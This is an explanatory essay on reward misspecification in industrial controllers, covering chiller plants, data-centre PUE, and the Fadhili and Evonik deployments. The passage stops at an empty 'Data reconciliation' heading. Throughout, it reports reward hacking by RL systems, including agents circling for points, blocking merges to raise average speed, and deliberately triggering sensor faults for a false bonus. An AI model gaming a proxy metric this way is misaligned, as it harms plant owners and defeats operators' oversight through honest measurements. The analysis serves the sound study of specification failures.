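# Whether measurable physical objectives make reward misspecification tractable in industrial control

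## What does an industrial controller optimise, and how can its objective be wrong?

An industrial controller is a device or program that reads a plant's sensors and adjusts its valves, pumps, fans and motors to keep the process running as its owners intend. Most controllers follow fixed rules or classical feedback formulas, but some choose actions to optimise a quantity that meters can measure, such as energy use, throughput (how much the plant makes per hour) or yield (how much of the raw material ends up as product). These include controllers trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which learn by trial and error to choose actions that maximise the sum of a numerical reward.

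The person who specifies a controller's objective can specify the wrong one. One view is that industry largely avoids this problem, which affects open-ended AI agents, because meters can measure most of what a plant is meant to achieve. The opposing view is that industry still has the problem because nobody measures certain harms well, such as equipment wear, drifting product quality and danger to workers.

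### The layers of plant control

The lowest level of a plant's control system consists of loops that each hold a measured quantity, such as the temperature of the water leaving a chiller, at a target value called the setpoint. The standard loop is the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which moves a valve or motor in response to the current gap between the reading and the setpoint, the gap accumulated so far, and how fast the gap is changing. These loops act within seconds, and their calculations don't include money.

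The supervisory controller sits above the loops. It chooses their setpoints and switches equipment on and off, while leaving the loops in place. It may be just a set of if-then rules. In refineries and petrochemical plants it is often model predictive control (MPC), which chooses actions by repeatedly optimising a forecast from a model of the plant, subject to limits. *Advanced control using decomposition and simple elements* (Skogestad, 2023) gives the formula that MPC typically minimises. At each step of the forecast, the formula adds a penalty for the squared distance of the outputs from their setpoints and another for the squared size of the controller's moves. An engineer picks the weight of each penalty.

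Those setpoints have to come from somewhere. Some plants have a further layer, real-time optimisation, which computes the most profitable steady setpoints from a plant model every few hours or days. Its formula is the plant's trading account, second by second:

cost = (feed price × feed) + (energy price × energy) − (product price × product)

Each layer passes its decisions to the layer below as setpoints. Skogestad's rule of thumb is that a layer should respond four to ten times more slowly than the one beneath it, so that the lower layer settles before a new setpoint arrives. Loops that track accurately will hold a mistaken setpoint as tightly as a sound one.

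Few plants have all the control layers. *Supervisory control*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes real-time optimisation as rare, MPC as much less common than people expected around 1990, and manual control as still common. Where the upper layers are missing, operators weigh energy against output by habit and rules of thumb, and nobody has had to write the trade-off as a formula.

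Safety interlocks stand apart from all of this. A safety interlock is an independent device that shuts equipment down when a reading crosses a limit, whatever the controller's commands. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, distinguishes the normal operating limits, within which ordinary control works, from the safe operating limits, which protective devices guard. It asks for enough independence between the two systems that one fault does not disable both. (In HSE's stricter vocabulary a device that shuts the plant down is a trip, and an interlock blocks a dangerous command beforehand. Plant talk often uses the one word for both.)

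### A reward computed from meters

RL can be added to this structure at several points. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) lists four options for heating and cooling: tuning an existing loop, replacing the loop, working with MPC, and generating setpoints from the supervisory layer. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar range of uses in chemical processing, including a design in which an RL controller sets the schedule and an MPC beneath it enforces the limits. RL usually goes in the supervisory layer, because the loops below can then stay as they are.

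In a cooling plant, a chiller moves heat from a loop of cold water that serves a building to a second loop, which carries it to a cooling tower outdoors. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes an RL controller that ran two such plants, one on a university campus and one in a mixed commercial building. The incumbent controller, which had run the plants before and remained available as a fallback, was a rule-based program from Trane, a maker of building systems.

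Every five minutes, the RL controller took in 50 readings and chose 12 values, a mix of setpoints and on-off commands. The reward for each five-minute step was the negative of the energy the chiller plant used in that step. A plant that draws a steady 600 kilowatts uses 50 kilowatt-hours in five minutes, so the reward is −50, and at 540 kilowatts it is −45.

Taken alone, this reward is highest when everything is off. A set of constraints keeps the building cool by imposing limits that the controller must respect rather than trade off. Luo and colleagues used 59 constraints on the controller's actions and 24 on later sensor readings. At each step, the program sampled about 100,000 permitted actions, discarded those that its model predicted would break a limit on the readings, and usually chose the one with the lowest predicted energy use, with an allowance for the model's uncertainty. According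 to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), control returned to the existing controller when no available action was safe. In three-month trials, with the two controllers running on alternate days, the RL controller saved 9% of the energy at one site and 13% at the other.

A controller can save energy by balancing the machines' power use against one another. For example, colder water from the tower takes more fan power but reduces the chiller's power use. *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026) shows that helping one machine can also increase total energy use, in this case in a small simulated plant. Raising the chilled water temperature made the chiller about 3% more efficient per degree, but it also required more flow. Pump power rises with roughly the cube of flow, so 10% more flow increases pump power by about a third. Both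 of the standard rules that raise the setpoint used slightly more energy overall than leaving it alone, but a reward based only on the chiller's meter would have counted them as improvements.

### True and proxy objectives

The true objective is everything the plant's owner, workers and customers would want counted, whether or not anyone measures it. The proxy objective is the formula the controller receives. Reward misspecification is a difference between the two. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, counts only differences that change the ranking of outcomes. By that standard, expressing a reward in kilowatt-hours instead of euros is harmless if the tariff is flat.

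Reward hacking means raising the proxy objective in a way that lowers the true objective. A standard example is in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Researchers trained an agent on a boat-racing game and used the game's score as the reward, assuming that it reflected the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it crashed, caught fire and never finished, it scored on average 20% more than human players. The post attributes such failures to the use of "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which counts against the view that easy measurement will make reward misspecification tractable in industrial control.

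A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, wrote nine deliberately faulty rewards for simulated traffic, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and a video game, and in five cases optimising the faulty reward lowered the true reward. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward hackable if switching from one way of acting to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true objective. For example, a robot might be meant to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. A reward for cleaning only two of the rooms is incomplete, but it never ranks a worse plan above a better one. A reward for cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

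Judging whether optimisation has lowered the true objective requires a baseline. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a base policy, an existing way of behaving under which the proxy and the true objective are correlated. It defines reward hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true objective worse than it was under the base policy. In a plant, the natural base policy is the incumbent controller. A new controller is hacking its reward if it cuts the energy bill but leaves the plant worse off than the incumbent did, but not if it merely saves less energy than it could have.

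Optimising a measure can weaken or reverse its link to what it stands for. This is called the Goodhart effect, an idea Skalse and colleagues trace to a 1975 work by Goodhart. Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation is an example. With ordinary drivers, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Their larger RL models, however, raised the average speed by stopping the cars they controlled from merging onto the highway. Traffic on the main road flowed faster, but the cars on the ramp stayed there, and the average journey took longer.

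### Four ways for the objective to go wrong

The simplest fault is a meter that misreads. When a single chiller runs, the water at its outlet should be the same temperature as the water in the common pipe it feeds, but Luo and colleagues' sensors gave different readings, and the gap jumped after a recalibration. Such errors affect the constraints more than the energy total. If a sensor reads one degree low, the water can run a degree above its limit while every logged temperature stays within it.

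An objective can be wrong even when its measurements are accurate, because someone has to choose how to weight them. *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025) describes a reward that stays strongly negative until an action meets the hard constraints, and only then counts power use and weighted penalties for problems such as switching chillers too often. Someone must therefore decide how many kilowatt-hours an avoided switch is worth. Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get people to specify such penalties and used limits instead. It is also hard to predict which wrong weights will cause harm. In Pan and colleagues' traffic experiments, setting the penalty on lane changes too low led to reward hacking, but setting the penalty on acceleration too low did not.

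A proxy objective can also omit a real cost of running the plant. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that an objective covering only one aspect of an environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so a robot rewarded only for moving a box will knock over a vase in its path for even a tiny advantage. Luo and colleagues' reward for a cooling system covers only the chiller plant and leaves out the fans that blow air through the building. If warmer water makes those fans work harder, the reward does not count the extra work. Formal results suggest that losses of this type can be very large.

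Last, the time horizon can be too short. The objective may include the right quantity and measure it accurately, but leave out effects that occur after the period it covers. Luo and colleagues trained their model to predict average power over a fixed look-ahead period, while mineral scale and dirt degrade a chiller over months to years. Any action that speeds up scaling will eventually raise the energy bill, but the forecast will not include that increase. For a related reason, the team did not let the RL controller choose the order in which chillers start. That order could change only every few weeks, and choosing it well meant predicting weeks ahead.

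Pan and colleagues classify the errors differently, into misweighting, ontological errors (using a different quantity to stand for the same idea, such as speed for journey time) and errors of scope, where the proxy covers only part of the relevant space or time. The first two are errors in the formula. Errors of scope include both the omitted cost and the short horizon, which are worth separating in a plant because an omitted cost needs a new term and often a new instrument, whereas a short horizon needs a longer forecast from instruments the plant may already have.

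### When the controller has simply learned badly

A controller with a good objective can also fail because it was poorly trained. Perfect learning and unlimited data would prevent such failures but not the harm from a wrong objective, which is how Amodei and colleagues distinguish the two.

Luo and colleagues met the second problem early on. Their historical data came from the incumbent controller, which repeated many of the same actions. A model trained on this data could predict energy use well while ignoring the actions, which made it useless for choosing between them, though the reward was not at fault. The team detected the problem by changing a setpoint in the model slightly, for instance by half a degree Fahrenheit, and checking whether the predicted energy use changed as engineers expected.

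A controller that has learned badly scores poorly on its proxy objective, and better training fixes this. When the objective is misspecified, the score looks excellent. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 cases of surprising AI behaviour, describes reward hacking as a system *correctly* optimising a flawed proxy. Better training can then make the outcome worse. Pan and colleagues found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true one, with the true reward sometimes dropping suddenly at a certain model size. A weak controller can therefore run for years on a flawed objective without trouble, until an upgrade exposes the flaw.

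### What "tractable" means

No one writes a perfect objective, and Dharna and colleagues report that experienced developers expect most reward functions to have loopholes. Calling reward misspecification tractable in industrial control therefore can't mean that it never occurs. Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that in relatively simple systems such faults "can be corrected without too much harm" during development, but add that they often go undetected inside a larger system. This suggests three tests for tractability.

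For misspecification to be tractable, the errors must be few enough to list. Luo and colleagues' 83 constraints show that a long list can be workable, but the list was incomplete at first. Facility managers could recognise when a situation broke a rule but struggled to state all the rules in advance. Some limits turned out to be too tight, and some combinations of limits left no permitted action.

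The effects of a wrong objective must become visible soon enough to correct it. An energy overrun appears on the next bill, but slow damage is harder to detect. Luo and colleagues alternated two controllers daily, which made their energy comparison fair. But because both controllers ran the same machines, the trial could not show which one caused any gradual wear.

The harm must also stay bounded until someone corrects the error. Switching back to the previous controller stops the waste of electricity within minutes, but it does not repair a cracked compressor or heal an injured hand.

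An error can pass one test and fail another. A cost that is missing from every list does little damage if it shows up within a day and amounts to a few kilowatt-hours. Any plant engineer would list corrosion, but it can go unnoticed from one inspection to the next.

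## Why might measurable objectives solve the problem?

The optimistic case depends on six premises about industrial plants. Each describes something a plant engineer has and the designer of an open-ended AI agent lacks. For comparison, a company might ask such an agent to improve its customer service and let it read files, write to customers and run code.

### Goals with units and prices

The first premise is that a plant's main goals are physical quantities. Feed and product are measured in tonnes per hour and electricity in kilowatt-hours, and many of the meters predate any learning controller because the plant buys and sells by them. Good customer service, by contrast, has no unit. A company could count closed complaints or average its survey scores, but an agent can raise either number without serving anyone better. A plant is a favourable case by the standard in *Key Concepts in AI Safety: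 Specification in Machine Learning*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The paper observes that many of machine learning's greatest advances came on tasks where good-enough proxies are relatively easy to find, and that finding one gets harder as the task grows more complex.

The second premise is that prices put these quantities on one scale. The plant's trading account does this. Reversing its sign gives the profit, which is the value of the products minus the cost of feed and energy (steam, electricity and other utilities). A poor yield appears in the account as feed that the plant paid for but could not sell. Skogestad (2012), in *Economic Plant-wide Control*, says writing down this function is "usually not very difficult". He leaves out fixed and capital costs because operating decisions do not affect them over the period he considers, about an hour. His later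 slides, *Part 2. Decomposition and optimal operation*, also leave out personnel costs.

Market prices remove much of the guesswork from choosing weights. Suppose steam costs €30 a tonne and the product sells for €600 a tonne. An extra tonne of steam is worth buying if it recovers more than 50 kg of product that would otherwise be wasted. Luo and colleagues struggled to get people to specify penalties for their cooling plants, but an engineer can look up the price of steam. No market price exists for weighing a customer's time against an honest answer from the customer-service agent. The plant's formula also works when prices change. In Skogestad's example of a distillation column, which separates liquids by boiling them, a high product price can make it best to boil as hard as the equipment allows, while at a lower price the extra recovery is not worth the energy. The best setpoints change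 with the prices, but the engineer doesn't have to rewrite the formula.

Engineers do not always use the prices they have. *Put the Correct Economics into Your Multivariable Controller* (2017), a talk at a refining conference, describes the usual practice as choosing whatever costs make the controller run where operators are comfortable. According to the talk, control engineers do this because they either do not want to fight the politics or do not know how to put in the right numbers. The talk treats the result as lost profit, and often it probably is. But operators may be uncomfortable for a reason the prices don't reflect, such as a pump that vibrates at high flow, and correcting the economics would then discard what they know.

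Engineers are also not trained to question the formula. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* says they typically take the objective as given and ask whether they can compute and deploy the best policy for it.

### Meters that check one another

Matter and energy are conserved, so one meter's readings can be checked against another's. If a column takes in 10 tonnes an hour and sends out 6 at the top and 3.5 at the bottom, half a tonne an hour is unaccounted for, and either a meter is wrong or the column is leaking or filling up. Similarly, the heat that a chiller sends to its cooling tower should roughly equal the heat it took from the building plus the electricity that drove it. If an agent reports 400 resolved complaints when it resolved 40, its company can't use a conservation law to detect the error and has to catch it another way.

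Engineers can use a balance to check a meter only if the plant measures every flow in the balance. If one flow is unmetered, they can calculate it from the balance, but they then have nothing to check the result against.

*Generalized Global Self-Optimizing Control for Chemical Processes* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which a plant's measurements contain all the information needed to choose the best inputs. The plant model must be smooth, and each input and disturbance must have a distinguishable effect on the measurements. The plant then needs only as many measurements as it has adjustable inputs and disturbances combined. For example, five measurements would be enough for a plant with two adjustable inputs and three disturbances, such as feed rate, feed composition and outdoor temperature. A controller could infer the disturbances from the measurements, then calculate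 the best inputs.

The result holds for noise-free meters. Every meter adds an error, and if those errors count as disturbances, the disturbances always outnumber the readings. Zhou and colleagues suggest filtering the data. More basically, their theorem assumes that somebody has already chosen a cost function. With five good meters, a controller can find the operating point that minimizes that function even if the function is wrong.

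### A few setpoints inside fixed limits

The fourth premise is that an industrial controller has few free variables. Skogestad gives the example of a simple distillation column with six valves. Two valves have to hold the liquid levels at the top and bottom, which do not affect the steady-state economics, and two more are commonly used to fix the feed rate and pressure. That leaves two quantities to choose, for example the purity of the top product and the purity of the bottom one. An engineer with a model of the column can plot profit over the full range of both.

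The customer-service agent can write any text and run any code, perhaps including code that edits the complaints database. A controller that outputs two numbers within fixed ranges has no comparable way to change its own score.

A short list of actions is still weaker protection than it appears, because a long sequence of simple moves allows many strategies. OpenAI's boat-racing agent could do little but steer, yet it found a lagoon where it could keep scoring points by circling instead of finishing the race. Skogestad's count of degrees of freedom applies to a plant at steady state, where the economics depend mostly on the operating point. A controller that changes its setpoints every few minutes has more options than a steady-state analysis shows.

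The fifth premise, and the one the argument depends on most, is that quality and safety enter as constraints. In Skogestad's formulation, the controller minimises cost subject to limits, each written as g ≤ 0. For a product that may contain at most 0.5% impurity, g is the impurity reading minus 0.5. *Part 2. Decomposition and optimal operation* lists limits on product quality, safety, the environment and equipment degradation. With safety as a constraint, nobody has to put a price on an injury, and no saving in steam can justify one. A company can also forbid its agent to mislead customers, but no instrument measures how close a reply comes to misleading them.

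Because readings and control are both imperfect, the setpoint has to stay some distance inside the limit. Skogestad calls this distance the back-off and illustrates it with a car under a speed limit of 80 km/h. If the speedometer can be wrong by 5 km/h and the cruise control can stray by 3, a driver who must never exceed the limit should set 72. The margin costs money:

loss = λ × back-off

λ is the profit the plant would gain from relaxing the limit by one unit. If raising the temperature limit by one degree is worth €20 an hour, a three-degree margin costs €60 an hour.

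The American Institute of Chemical Engineers teaches that, with few exceptions, the most profitable way to run a process is as close as feasible to one or more constraints. Better control reduces the variation in a reading, so engineers can move the setpoint closer to the limit. An optimist can fairly say that the limits govern what the controller does. A good optimiser will therefore take the plant to the edge of whatever limits the engineers wrote down, and a quantity that nobody limited may lose the margin that looser control happened to give it.

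### Quick results and a controller to fall back on

The last premise is that mistakes show early and engineers can undo them. A bad setpoint raises the steam reading within the same shift, and the existing controller can take over again, as it could in Luo and colleagues' cooling trials. By contrast, the company with the customer-service agent may learn only after a year that its customers were leaving. By then it may have no earlier system to restore, and restoring one would not bring the customers back.

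This speed comes partly from Skogestad's formula, which includes only the costs that operation can change within about an hour.

### What two plants have reported

The most ambitious deployment is at the oil company Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant's acid gas removal unit washes raw natural gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb the hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide in it. The unit then heats the solution with steam to drive off the two absorbed gases and reuses it. Yokogawa (2025), the Japanese automation company that built the controllers, announced that several RL agents now run this process directly, without an operator approving each move.

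Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator of the plant and evaluated them before connecting them to the existing control system, whose safety functions stayed in place. It rolled them out in three phases, giving them control of more of the unit each time. Yokogawa reports 10% to 15% less amine and steam, around 5% less power, steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions.

These are initial results, and the company said a detailed evaluation was still under way. The announcement says the savings came "despite ambient condition changes", but it does not give the comparison period or explain how Yokogawa adjusted for weather and for the amount and composition of the gas. It also has no figures for the purity of the treated gas, corrosion or safety incidents. *AI agency*, an article in the trade magazine Engineer Live, adds that less amine degradation and steadier temperatures contribute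 to lower maintenance, but gives no figure for the reduction.

The missing figures matter because a 15% saving in steam cannot by itself rule out two problems. If "less amine" means that less solution circulates, each litre has to carry more acid gas, which could damage the pipes, or more acid gas stays in the product, which would lower its quality. Neither problem necessarily occurred at Fadhili, and a limit on gas purity would prevent the second.

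Evonik Oxeno, a German company, makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons. One of its columns separates 1-butene, a raw material for other chemicals, from molecules so similar that the separation takes a lot of energy. Evonik's *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026) describes how engineers checked a physical simulation of the process against operating data, ran it for more than a million scenarios, and trained fast models on the results. Historical data alone would not have been enough, because the plant had operated in only a fraction of its possible states. The models now recommend operating conditions on a dashboard within seconds, and the operators decide whether to follow them.

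The researchers published their method in *Chemical Engineering & Technology* in October 2026. According to the trade magazine Chemical Processing, the paper reports that the column's daily steam consumption fell by an average of 6% after the dashboard arrived in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Evonik's own article gives the same figure for *specific* steam consumption, which normally means steam per tonne of product. The difference matters because a plant can cut its daily steam consumption simply by making less. Evonik also reports that carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than 8.8%.

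The 6% at Evonik comes from comparing a working plant before and after, so anything else that changed after late 2024, including how closely the operators watched their steam, could account for part of it. Luo and colleagues could alternate two controllers from day to day, which evened out differences in weather and load. Quality was reported for Evonik, unlike for Fadhili, but neither account of the Evonik project reports wear or safety.

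Evonik's explanation of the saving fits the optimistic argument well. Plants like this one often run with a safety margin on purity, the back-off discussed earlier, which uses extra energy. The models save energy by finding conditions that meet the specification with a smaller margin.

The Evonik result cannot show how the same objective would work without operators between the models and the control system. An operator who thinks a recommendation is hard on the equipment can ignore it, and the steam figures would not show how often that happened. Evonik Oxeno is now developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system, which would weaken or remove that check.

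A newer pilot is more cautious about measurement. Evonik and the industrial AI software company Imubit are testing models that quantify the trade-offs among throughput, yield, stability and energy cost within a defined operating boundary at an Evonik plant in Singapore (Evonik and Imubit, 2026). The models only advise, and the partners are setting up baselines and measurement methods as part of the pilot. They also want to estimate catalyst life in real time. Catalysts wear slowly, and an hourly profit formula would miss that wear. The announcement contains no results.

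### Getting what can be measured

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that some goals are easy to measure. In his essay *What failure looks like* (2019), he warns of a gradual catastrophe in which machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure than goals they can't.

Christiano gives the example of someone who wants a voter, Bob, to vote for Alice, and who can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whatever works. Helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice takes understanding instead, because no quick result shows which attempts succeeded. Measurable goals have always been easier to pursue, but machine learning widens the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies using only a score. Christiano expects institutions to be steered by such scores until the scores no longer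 reflect what they were meant to measure. For instance, police forces would reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints.

Christiano's argument is about whole societies, but it applies fairly directly to a plant. Optimisers can test thousands of setpoints against a steam meter, so steam use improves. The condition of the pipes improves only as fast as people come to understand it, and where the two goals conflict, steam use tends to take priority. Quick feedback makes this worse, since Christiano's worry is about goals that are easy to measure over short periods. On this view, good meters for energy and yield put everything else at risk.

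Christiano's own essay partly supports the optimistic view. He grants that people will cope for a while by noticing problems, improving proxies and adding restrictions, and he expects this to fail once the system becomes too complex for human reasoning. A column with two free setpoints and a page of limits is far simpler than that. In a comment under the essay, he adds that even in the typical case where alignment fails, he expects people to avoid the most overt failures, such as AI systems compromising their own sensors, at least for a long time. Most routes to a corrupted sensor leave hints along the way that a weaker AI could recognise. In a plant, mass and energy balances would supply some of those hints.

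There is also a historical precedent for a badly wrong objective doing no harm in a problem where every quantity was a number. George Dantzig, who invented the simplex algorithm for optimisation in the 1940s, once had a computer plan his diet. Its first answer included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next answer included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more rounds he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

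But Dantzig could check his diet program's advice before following it, as operators can with Evonik's dashboard. The agents at Fadhili act on the plant directly. Their mistakes may also be harder to notice than 500 gallons of vinegar, since a pipe whose wall is thinning slightly faster than last year looks the same from outside.

The disagreement is about where savings come from. Christiano's argument applies when the optimiser improves the measured quantity by making something else worse. If the 1-butene was purer than any customer needed, Evonik lost nothing of value when it stopped paying for the extra purity. If a plant saves steam by making each litre of amine absorb more acid gas, it may be corroding its pipes faster. The steam meter gives the same reading in both cases, so engineers have to trace the physical cause of each saving before they can count it as a gain.

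## Is a metered quantity the same as the quantity that matters?

The case that measurable objectives make reward misspecification tractable is strongest for energy, throughput and yield, because plants meter all three, know what they are worth and can often check one meter against another. But even ignoring wear and safety, a controller can improve one of these numbers while the plant uses more energy or earns less money. This can happen if the formula combines accurate readings in a misleading way, a sensor is wrong, or the controller relies on an inaccurate model.

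### Ratios and their boundaries

Data centres usually report their energy efficiency as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy the site uses divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.0 would mean that cooling, lighting and power conversion used no energy.

Suppose the computing equipment draws 1,000 kW, including 50 kW for the small fans inside the servers, and the cooling plant draws another 300 kW. The PUE is 1,300 ÷ 1,000, or 1.30. The operator then supplies the servers with warmer air. The cooling plant's power falls to 240 kW, but the server fans speed up and draw 120 kW. The computing equipment now draws 1,070 kW and the whole site 1,310 kW, so the PUE is 1,310 ÷ 1,070, or 1.22. The ratio has improved because the fans' power counts as computing, yet the site uses 10 kW more to do the same work.

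The US government's ENERGY STAR guide *How to Balance Ambient Data Center Setpoints with IT Equipment Energy Use* gives an example with a larger effect. When an operator raises the air temperature at the servers from 79°F to 84°F, cooling energy falls by 10%, but the computing equipment uses 20% more energy, mostly for fans. PUE improves while the site's total consumption rises by 8%, or 80,000 kWh. Those figures fit a site that started with 600,000 kWh of computing and 400,000 kWh of cooling, where PUE would fall from 1.67 to 1.50. The example is illustrative, but Jon Summers of the Research Institutes of Sweden has studied the effect in a research data centre. According to Data Center Dynamics' *warm data centers is the consensus over*, his work suggests that cutting the cooling energy outside the racks makes servers use more energy for the same calculations.

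The data center industry has known for years that power usage effectiveness (PUE) can fall as servers draw more power. AIwire (2012) described a paper from the Green Grid, an industry group, in which this happened when servers ran warmer. The paper did not recommend manipulating the ratio this way, and an engineer can refrain from doing so, but a controller with PUE as its objective would be rewarded for the extra fan power.

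Metering the server fans separately and counting them as cooling could fix the fan problem, but it would not be enough in the liquid-cooled data centres now being built for AI. Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026), in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, simulated such systems in 57 cities. Warmer cooling water lets a site run its chillers for fewer hours, but it also makes the chips hotter, so they leak more current. With evaporative cooling, total energy was lowest with water at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco, but the cooling part of the PUE kept improving above those temperatures. Leakage current flows through the same chips as the current that does the computing, so a power meter cannot separate them, and the objective has to be total energy for a given amount of computing.

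PUE can also get worse when a data centre saves energy. *Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Dynamic Management of Computing and Cooling Energy* (2023) points out that cutting the computers' energy without changing the cooling raises the ratio. If better software cuts the 1,000 kW of computing to 900 kW and cooling stays at 300 kW, PUE rises from 1.30 to 1.33. At the supercomputing facility in *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), PUE stayed close to 1.05 for most of the year but also rose noticeably when there was little computing to do, because some pump and fan power is fixed. A controller that could also schedule the computing could therefore improve the ratio by running unnecessary jobs.

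PUE also counts only electricity. *Sustainability Assessment of Future Accelerators* (2025) notes that a site can lower its PUE by evaporating more water, which the ratio does not include. Water use depends heavily on control settings. In Zhang and colleagues' simulations, raising the outdoor temperature at which the water spray starts, from 1°C to 20°C, cut median water use from 1.21 to 0.37 litres per kWh. Water is at least metered and priced, so an engineer can add it to the formula without buying an instrument, though the price may not reflect local scarcity.

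Energy per tonne of product is the factory equivalent of PUE. Suppose a plant draws 200 kW regardless of output, plus 50 kWh for each tonne it makes. At 10 tonnes an hour it uses 700 kWh, or 70 kWh per tonne. At 20 tonnes an hour it uses 1,200 kWh, or 60 kWh per tonne. The ratio has improved by 14%, although no machine has become more efficient. If customers want only 10 tonnes an hour, the plant uses the extra 500 kWh to make product it cannot sell. If Evonik's 6% steam saving is measured per tonne, higher output could explain some or all of it.

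Yield is misleading when a plant measures how much product flows out but not how pure it is. Suppose a column receives 100 kg of feed containing 60 kg of the chemical that the plant sells. The column draws off 55 kg at 99% purity at one setting and 65 kg at 88% purity at another. Yield measured by flow rises from 55% to 65% of the feed, but more than 7 kg of the extra 10 kg is impurity, and customers may reject all 65 kg. To count only saleable product, the plant needs a purity analyser or a soft sensor, which is a model that estimates purity from easier measurements.

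Replacing a ratio with a total avoids some of these problems, but then the formula has to specify what the plant must deliver. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) built a simulated cooling plant and a set of exercises of increasing difficulty for RL controllers. The easiest exercise had no temperature limits and let the controller run either zero chillers or one. All three RL algorithms learned to run none in about 100 training steps. A harder exercise limited the temperature of the chilled water and ended the run if the controller chose zero or three chillers. This better specification made learning harder, and only one of the three algorithms found the best policy.

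A plant's trading account handles most of this correctly because it uses total feed, total energy and the product actually sold. A company that has chosen a misleading ratio can usually find the mistake with the meters it already owns, by looking at the total alongside the ratio.

### When sensors disagree

Totals still depend on sensors, which have errors. Random noise mostly averages out over many readings, but bias, an error in a constant direction, does not. Many sensors also drift, so their bias changes over weeks or months until a technician recalibrates them.

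A meter's bias does not always affect a controller's choices. If a site's only power meter reads 5% low, the setting that uses the least power still has the lowest reading. But suppose a plant can run either of two chillers, one drawing 102 kW and the other 100 kW, and only the first chiller's meter reads 5% low, showing about 97 kW. A controller that minimises metered power will choose the first chiller, which is less efficient, and the log will show a saving of 3 kW.

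Luo and colleagues found many such faults in the data from their cooling trials. Some sensors were stuck on one value, some jumped suddenly, and others gave physically implausible readings. Some used different units from the limits the team had written for them. The team could recalculate some values or infer them from other variables, and dropped others from the training data. Engineers discovered some problems only when they watched the controller closely or found that the building's system had removed it from control.

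In one episode, a chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the sensor on the common supply pipe. Each chiller's low-level loop used the chiller's own sensor to hold the outlet water at the setpoint, but the supply sensor was used to check whether the water was within its 45°F limit. A chiller set to 45°F therefore produced water that the supply sensor recorded as 43°F. To make the supply water as warm as the limit allowed, the RL controller learned from the data to raise the chiller's setpoint to 47°F, which brought the supply reading to 45°F.

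Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement that the controller discovered, because it corrected for a miscalibrated sensor. Whether it was one depends on which sensor was right:

| Accurate sensor | True water temperature at a 45°F setpoint | True water temperature at a 47°F setpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Supply pipe | 43°F | 45°F, at the limit |
| Chiller | 45°F | 47°F, 2°F over the limit |
| Neither, with the truth halfway between | 44°F | 46°F, 1°F over the limit |

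If the supply sensor was accurate, the old setting had been wasting energy by making the water colder than necessary. If the chiller's sensor was accurate, the controller saved energy by providing less cooling than the building's managers had asked for, even though the log showed it obeying the limit. Every row of the log would contain the same readings and rewards in either case, so more training on the same data could not determine which sensor was accurate.

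The jump after recalibration suggests that the chillers' sensors had drifted, which is some evidence for the favourable interpretation. But that jump may not belong to the same episode, and Luo and colleagues note that even perfectly calibrated sensors can differ slightly because they sit at different places in the pipework. Water that is 2°F too warm might only leave the air in an office somewhat warm and damp, but the same error would matter more in a reactor close to its temperature limit.

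If a technician recalibrated the chiller's sensor overnight and the controller kept sending a 47°F setpoint, the water would measure 47°F on both thermometers. That breach would at least be visible immediately. Luo and colleagues also retrained their model every day, so it could learn the new relationship.

A controller may also learn to cause a sensor fault if the fault increases its reward. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, added such faults to simulated robots. A four-legged robot's motion sensor malfunctioned and gave a false bonus when the robot hit the ground hard while moving forward. A running robot's optical sensor failed in a way that increased the reward when the robot's front end dipped low at high speed. Random movements were unlikely to trigger either fault, but agents trained with a standard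 RL algorithm learned to trigger them, at the expense of their intended movement.

The researchers designed the faults and chose the size of the bonuses, so the experiment cannot show how often plants contain something similar. It does show that an RL agent may not treat a fault as noise. If a flow meter reads low whenever bubbles enter the liquid, and the plant rewards its controller for using less solvent, a controller that compares many thousands of possible actions will tend to favour the ones that make bubbles.

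Opryshko and colleagues also tested a defence. When a reward differs from what the agent's reward model predicts, the agent forecasts how it would behave with and without learning from that experience. It discards the experience if, by its current estimates, learning from it would lead to worse behaviour. Agents with this defence did about as well as agents trained on the true reward. The method needs some initial data in which nobody has exploited the fault, so a plant's old logs may be unsuitable if they contain faulty readings throughout.

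### Data reconciliation

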